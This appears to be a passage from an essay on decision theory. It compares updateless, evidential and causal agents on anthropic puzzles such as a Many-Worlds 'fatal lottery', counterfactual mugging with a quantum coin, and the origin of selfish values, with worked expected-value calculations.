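| Flourishing, prediction wrong | 0.005 | no button, 1,000 | button, 1,000 |
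| Extinct, prediction right | 0.495 | no button, 0 | button, 0 |
| Extinct, prediction wrong | 0.005 | button, −1 | no button, 0 |

Naive updating counts only the cells with a button:

V(press) = (0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × (−1)) / 0.5 = 989

V(don't press) = (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0) / 0.5 = 10

Pseudo-Bayesian choice leaves out the division, which gives 494.5 and 5. By both rules the agent presses, as if that could save humanity. The updateless agent counts every cell:

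V(press) = 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5

V(don't press) = 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 500

They don't press.

Humanity has the same even chance of flourishing under both policies, and the policy only determines where the button appears. An agent with a policy of pressing usually receives it in a flourishing world, while an agent with a policy of not pressing usually receives it after humanity has died out. Both rivals judge a policy only by the worlds where the agent has the button, so they wrongly treat moving the button to a better world as an improvement to the world itself. Once the calculation includes the worlds where the agent wakes without a button, the policy of pressing only adds a 0.5 chance of paying the fine, without any benefit.

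An evidential agent who updates on receiving the button also presses it, unlike a causal agent, because pressing is strong evidence that humanity is flourishing. An evidential agent can avoid this mistake by using prior probabilities to judge whole policies. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls this approach updateless EDT.

Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem need not press the button. If they could bind themselves before Newcomb's predictor acted, they would want to commit to taking one box, because the predictor would then put a million in the closed box, but committing to press the button would do nothing for humanity.

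The two rivals agree here only because the agent has a 0.5 chance of receiving the button under either policy. Suppose instead that Omega, who is now never wrong, creates the agent only if they would press a button. The agent cares about the world as a whole, and values it at −10 with them in it and −20 without. The updateless agent presses, because −10 is better than −20. Naive updating gives 0/0 for not pressing. A pseudo-Bayesian agent compares −10 with the zero that their rule gives to a world without them, and doesn't press. Adding 100 to every utility would leave their preferences unchanged, but they would then compare 90 with 0 and press. Pseudo-Bayesian choice therefore requires a judgement about the value of not existing. Fallenstein finds no such judgement in ordinary updating and rejects the pseudo-Bayesian rule as a way to represent it.

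### Planning for the fatal lottery

The updateless agent observes nothing between planning to enter the fatal lottery and entering it, so they have no evidence to set aside. Their choice depends on their utility function.

Many-Worlds can fit into the simple rule in two ways. The first treats each branch as a possible world and uses its weight as the prior probability. The formula then adds up utility over all branches, which is all-branch valuation. As before, entering is worth 55 and declining is worth 100, so the agent declines.

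The other way is to treat the whole branching universe as one world and use prior probabilities only for common uncertainties, such as a digit of π. The agent can then rank whole universes however they like, including by the average over survivors. An agent who ranks them by this average values entering at 110, so they enter.

Being updateless removes this egoist's earlier preference reversal, because they now keep to their plan to decline. With different payoffs, they would have planned to enter and then done so. If the life on the bad side of the split before the lottery had been worth 90 instead of 0, entering would have been worth (110 + 2 × 90)/3 ≈ 96.7 beforehand, compared with 95 for declining.

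The egoist's choice also depends on how early they plan. Suppose they plan from so far back that only a tiny fraction ε of the branches lead to the lottery, and their successors in the other branches have lives worth A on average. Compared with A, declining changes the survivors' average by about ε(100 − A), and entering changes it by about 0.5ε(110 − A). Entering is better only if A is above 90. The average altruist made the same comparison when the extinction gamble left a large population unaffected.

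An egoist with a good life and an A of 50 would therefore decline. They would enter for a prize worth more than 50, while an all-branch egoist would want more than 100. An early start makes this egoist more cautious, but they still don't count death as a loss in itself.

Fallenstein accepts that an agent with unusual preferences should act on them. The question came up in a simpler case with the same biased coin. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks one agent to choose H or T. H makes humanity flourish and T destroys the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would say after heads, then destroyed the world if the prediction was H and made humanity flourish if it was T. The updateless agent says T because this gives humanity a 99.9% chance of flourishing by the prior probabilities, even though it destroys the world the agent is in.

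One reader objected that someone might care only about the world they actually occupy, and would therefore say H. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory should not dictate what people value, and that *SUDT* would also recommend H to this person. A survivors-only egoist could say the same about the fatal lottery.

Fallenstein doubts, however, that people have preferences like these. One reason is that Fallenstein would still care what happened in the real world even as a merely possible person whose decisions could somehow affect it. The other, which also came up in the creation case, is that these preferences require assigning a value to not existing. Neither reason shows that a survivors-only egoist is irrational.

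### What happens if everyone plays

Turchin has another reason for thinking that, under UDT, an agent shouldn't play the fatal lottery. If everybody kept playing, he says, the world would soon be empty and money would lose its value, so everybody would eventually lose.

In his example, each player survives a round with a weight of 0.1. If a separate quantum event decides each player's fate, a survivor of the first round will find about a tenth of the others alive, and a survivor of the second will find about a hundredth. If 8 billion people start, a survivor of ten rounds could expect to find fewer than one other person alive.

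A survivors-only egoist cares about the fact that survivors would see the world empty only so far as it makes their lives worse. Suppose life in the emptied world is worth 50, even with the prize. The survivors' average is then 50 if everyone plays and 100 if nobody does, so an updateless egoist who expects everyone to follow the same policy will refuse. If only one person in a thousand follows the same policy, playing removes about 0.09% of the population in the first round, and the survivors will hardly notice. If a single quantum event decides for everyone at once, the survivors lose nobody, and universal play is worth 110 again, provided the prize keeps its value.

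Turchin thinks both causal and evidential decision theory recommend defecting in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and he presents UDT as a remedy. He is right about causal decision theory, but an evidential agent cooperates with people who reason the same way. An evidential egoist who expected everyone else to make the same choice would refuse this lottery for the same reason as the updateless one.

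Turchin's conclusion holds for an updateless agent who values all branches, since that agent would refuse to play even if no one else played. For an egoist who values only the branches where they survive, whether it holds depends on how many people play, whether their fates are independent, and how much the survivors would miss the others.

### A mugging with a quantum coin

Updateless and evidential agents can also disagree when nobody's life is at stake. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines that Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that they would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

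0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

An updateless agent therefore pays. An agent who has updated on tails sees only a loss of $100.

Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all Many-Worlds branches by weight, so that paying brings no real benefit to anyone. With a quantum coin, the agent's twin in another branch of equal weight receives $10,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay.

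An egoist still has no reason to pay. Paying is strong evidence that the twin is $10,000 richer, but the twin split from the egoist at the toss and so is not their successor. Carroll's philanthropist made a similar request to a losing self. Before the toss, the egoist would gladly have made a binding promise to pay, because both twins would be their successors. Survivors-only valuation makes no difference, because everyone survives.

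An evidential altruist who counts the twin's money equally with their own has a reason to pay. They know they are in the tails branch, but their choice is evidence about the prediction and so about how much the twin receives. Weighting both branches equally, they again value paying at 4,950. A causal altruist keeps the money because the prediction has already been made and paying cannot help the twin.

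| Agent who has seen tails | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential egoist | keeps $100 | keeps $100 |
| Causal altruist | keeps $100 | keeps $100 |
| Evidential altruist | keeps $100 | pays |
| Updateless agent with values fixed before the toss | pays | pays |

The quantum coin changes only the evidential altruist's decision. One reader of Nesov's puzzle suggested that the payer should think of themselves as taking a loss for a team of their own copies, half of whom are winning. Another reader did not want to take a loss for those copies. The two disagree about whom to care about, which no decision theory will settle.

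Fallenstein also considers a coin that Omega tossed a million years ago and that would have turned the sky green if it had landed the other way. In 2010, Fallenstein argued against paying because everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody was ever in a position to benefit from becoming someone who pays. Fallenstein later decided that an updateless agent should pay, because people who had grown up under a green sky would reason the same way. If the coin was quantum, such people might really exist. But even an egoist who planned from birth would have no successors under a green sky, and so nothing to gain from paying. Paying therefore requires concern for people who were never part of the agent's own future.

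A reader of Nesov raises a different problem by adding a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent thinks beforehand that No-mega will appear with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p and a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p). Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent with a higher p would therefore refuse Omega after Omega had appeared. So whether an updateless agent pays depends on what other predictors they thought they might meet.

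### How a self comes to prefer itself

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. The first has a utility function that depends only on what the agent perceives. The second has fixed preferences about the world, which include a detailed description of the individual it should favour. The third starts out caring about everyone, and whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

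Agents with the first and third designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so they would want to redesign themselves beforehand. The second design avoids this problem but relies on a detailed description of the agent, which humans are not born with in their brains. A reader suggests that a brain could instead pick out the right person by pointing to whoever it belongs to. This works for someone with a single future, but after a quantum toss the same pointer picks out a different person in each branch.

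The egoist in a branching world is much like the third design. Before the toss they care about two successors, and afterwards each successor cares only about their own future. Wei Dai illustrates the conflict with an agent who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other copy. The agent, who cares equally about both copies, hopes this copy will choose the two units. But if the copy is also selfish, they will take the one unit for themselves.

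Wei Dai sees two ways to remove the conflict. The agent could freeze their values now and keep caring about everyone they currently count as a successor, even after those people have separated from them. Or the agent could decide that each narrowing of their concern was a mistake, and rewind their values to an earlier time. If they rewound to just before the toss, they would pay Omega. If they rewound to before their first observation, they would have no reason to favour themselves over anyone else, and would no longer be an egoist. Wei Dai also considers keeping the conflict, if people value a decision theory that is not too alien to them, and he does not choose among the three options.

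In his reply to Fallenstein, he says that UDT is incompatible with selfishness. If someone copies an updateless agent, both copies will divide their concern between copy 1 and copy 2 in the same way, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish person would favour itself. This is a serious problem for an updateless egoist. Such an agent is possible if it freezes its values at some date, but the theory does not specify which date.

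Wei Dai also suggests a compromise, in which people care about the twin but less than about themselves. In his version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 and the reward is only $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Someone who counts the twin's money at a fraction k of their own pays only if 101k is more than 100, so k must be above about 0.99. In Nesov's version, k need only be above 0.01. A person could reasonably pay in Nesov's version and refuse in Dai's, and this seems closer to how people care about one another than caring equally or not at all. But before the toss, they would still have preferred to bind themselves to pay in both.

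### Objections to updatelessness

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes the same view of the mugging as of Briggs's bets. It argues that an agent who can commit beforehand should do so, but that an agent "born into" the problem should not pay, because the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". With a quantum coin, that world does exist, so an altruist cannot ignore it for this reason, although an egoist can still say that nobody there is their successor.

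Defenders of UDT often appeal to stability. An agent who expects to face Omega tomorrow would choose today to become someone who pays, so it seems strange to recommend a theory that its followers would abandon. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some positive results for several versions of UDT. One reply to DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that agents will often have reason to make themselves updateless and stop favouring themselves. Most agents might then descend from ones that did, and it would be odd if updating were correct but rare. This is weak evidence against updating, since a way of reasoning can be correct even if agents have an incentive to give it up.

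Consistency over time does not require updatelessness either. A reader commenting on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points to an existing philosophical theory called sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts their own later choices and makes only plans that they will carry out. They foresee that they will refuse Omega, so they never plan to pay. Wei Dai replies that before the toss, this agent would still rather become someone who pays. A sophisticated survivors-only egoist who faced the earlier preference reversal would also rather become updateless.

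Soto mainly objects that updateless agents depend heavily on their early beliefs. An agent who lets later information affect their acts can respond better to the world, but others may be able to exploit this. An agent whose acts do not depend on later information is harder to exploit, but may be committed to a bad policy adopted when they knew very little. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responds that updateless agents do not refuse to learn, since their policies can include responses to new information. Soto agrees, but replies that the agent must still use their early beliefs to decide how much their acts should depend on that information.

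The problem is worse for mathematical facts. Omega could use a digit of π instead of a coin, and a fully updateless agent would then pay for the sake of a world where that digit was different. No branch of Many-Worlds is such a world, because π is the same in all of them. Another reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* would therefore update on calculations but not on observations, and accepts that this means losing money to an Omega who uses π. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two, and thinks other agents might not respect it anyway.

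An agent's early beliefs can also leave out possibilities it has not thought of yet. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises this worry about advanced AI systems, which might rush to commit before their rivals and then handle new ideas badly. People could have the same trouble with Many-Worlds if they settled on a policy before hearing of the theory. They would have given it no prior probability, and their policy might not cover fatal branches.

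*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that an extreme demand for consistency can conflict with learning. Its author has since objected that an updateless agent with very broad early beliefs will keep making sacrifices for universes that its designers know are not real. The author advises anyone who wants to be updateless to start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know now. The objection applies only partly to other quantum branches, since the people in them exist if Many-Worlds is true. But an agent who starts from today's beliefs will not pay Omega for a toss they already know they lost yesterday.

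An all-branch egoist can take this advice without changing their mind about the fatal lottery, because they prefer to decline it whatever point they plan from. A survivors-only egoist whose lives in other branches are worth 50 on average will decline the lottery if they plan from far enough back, but enter it if they plan from today.
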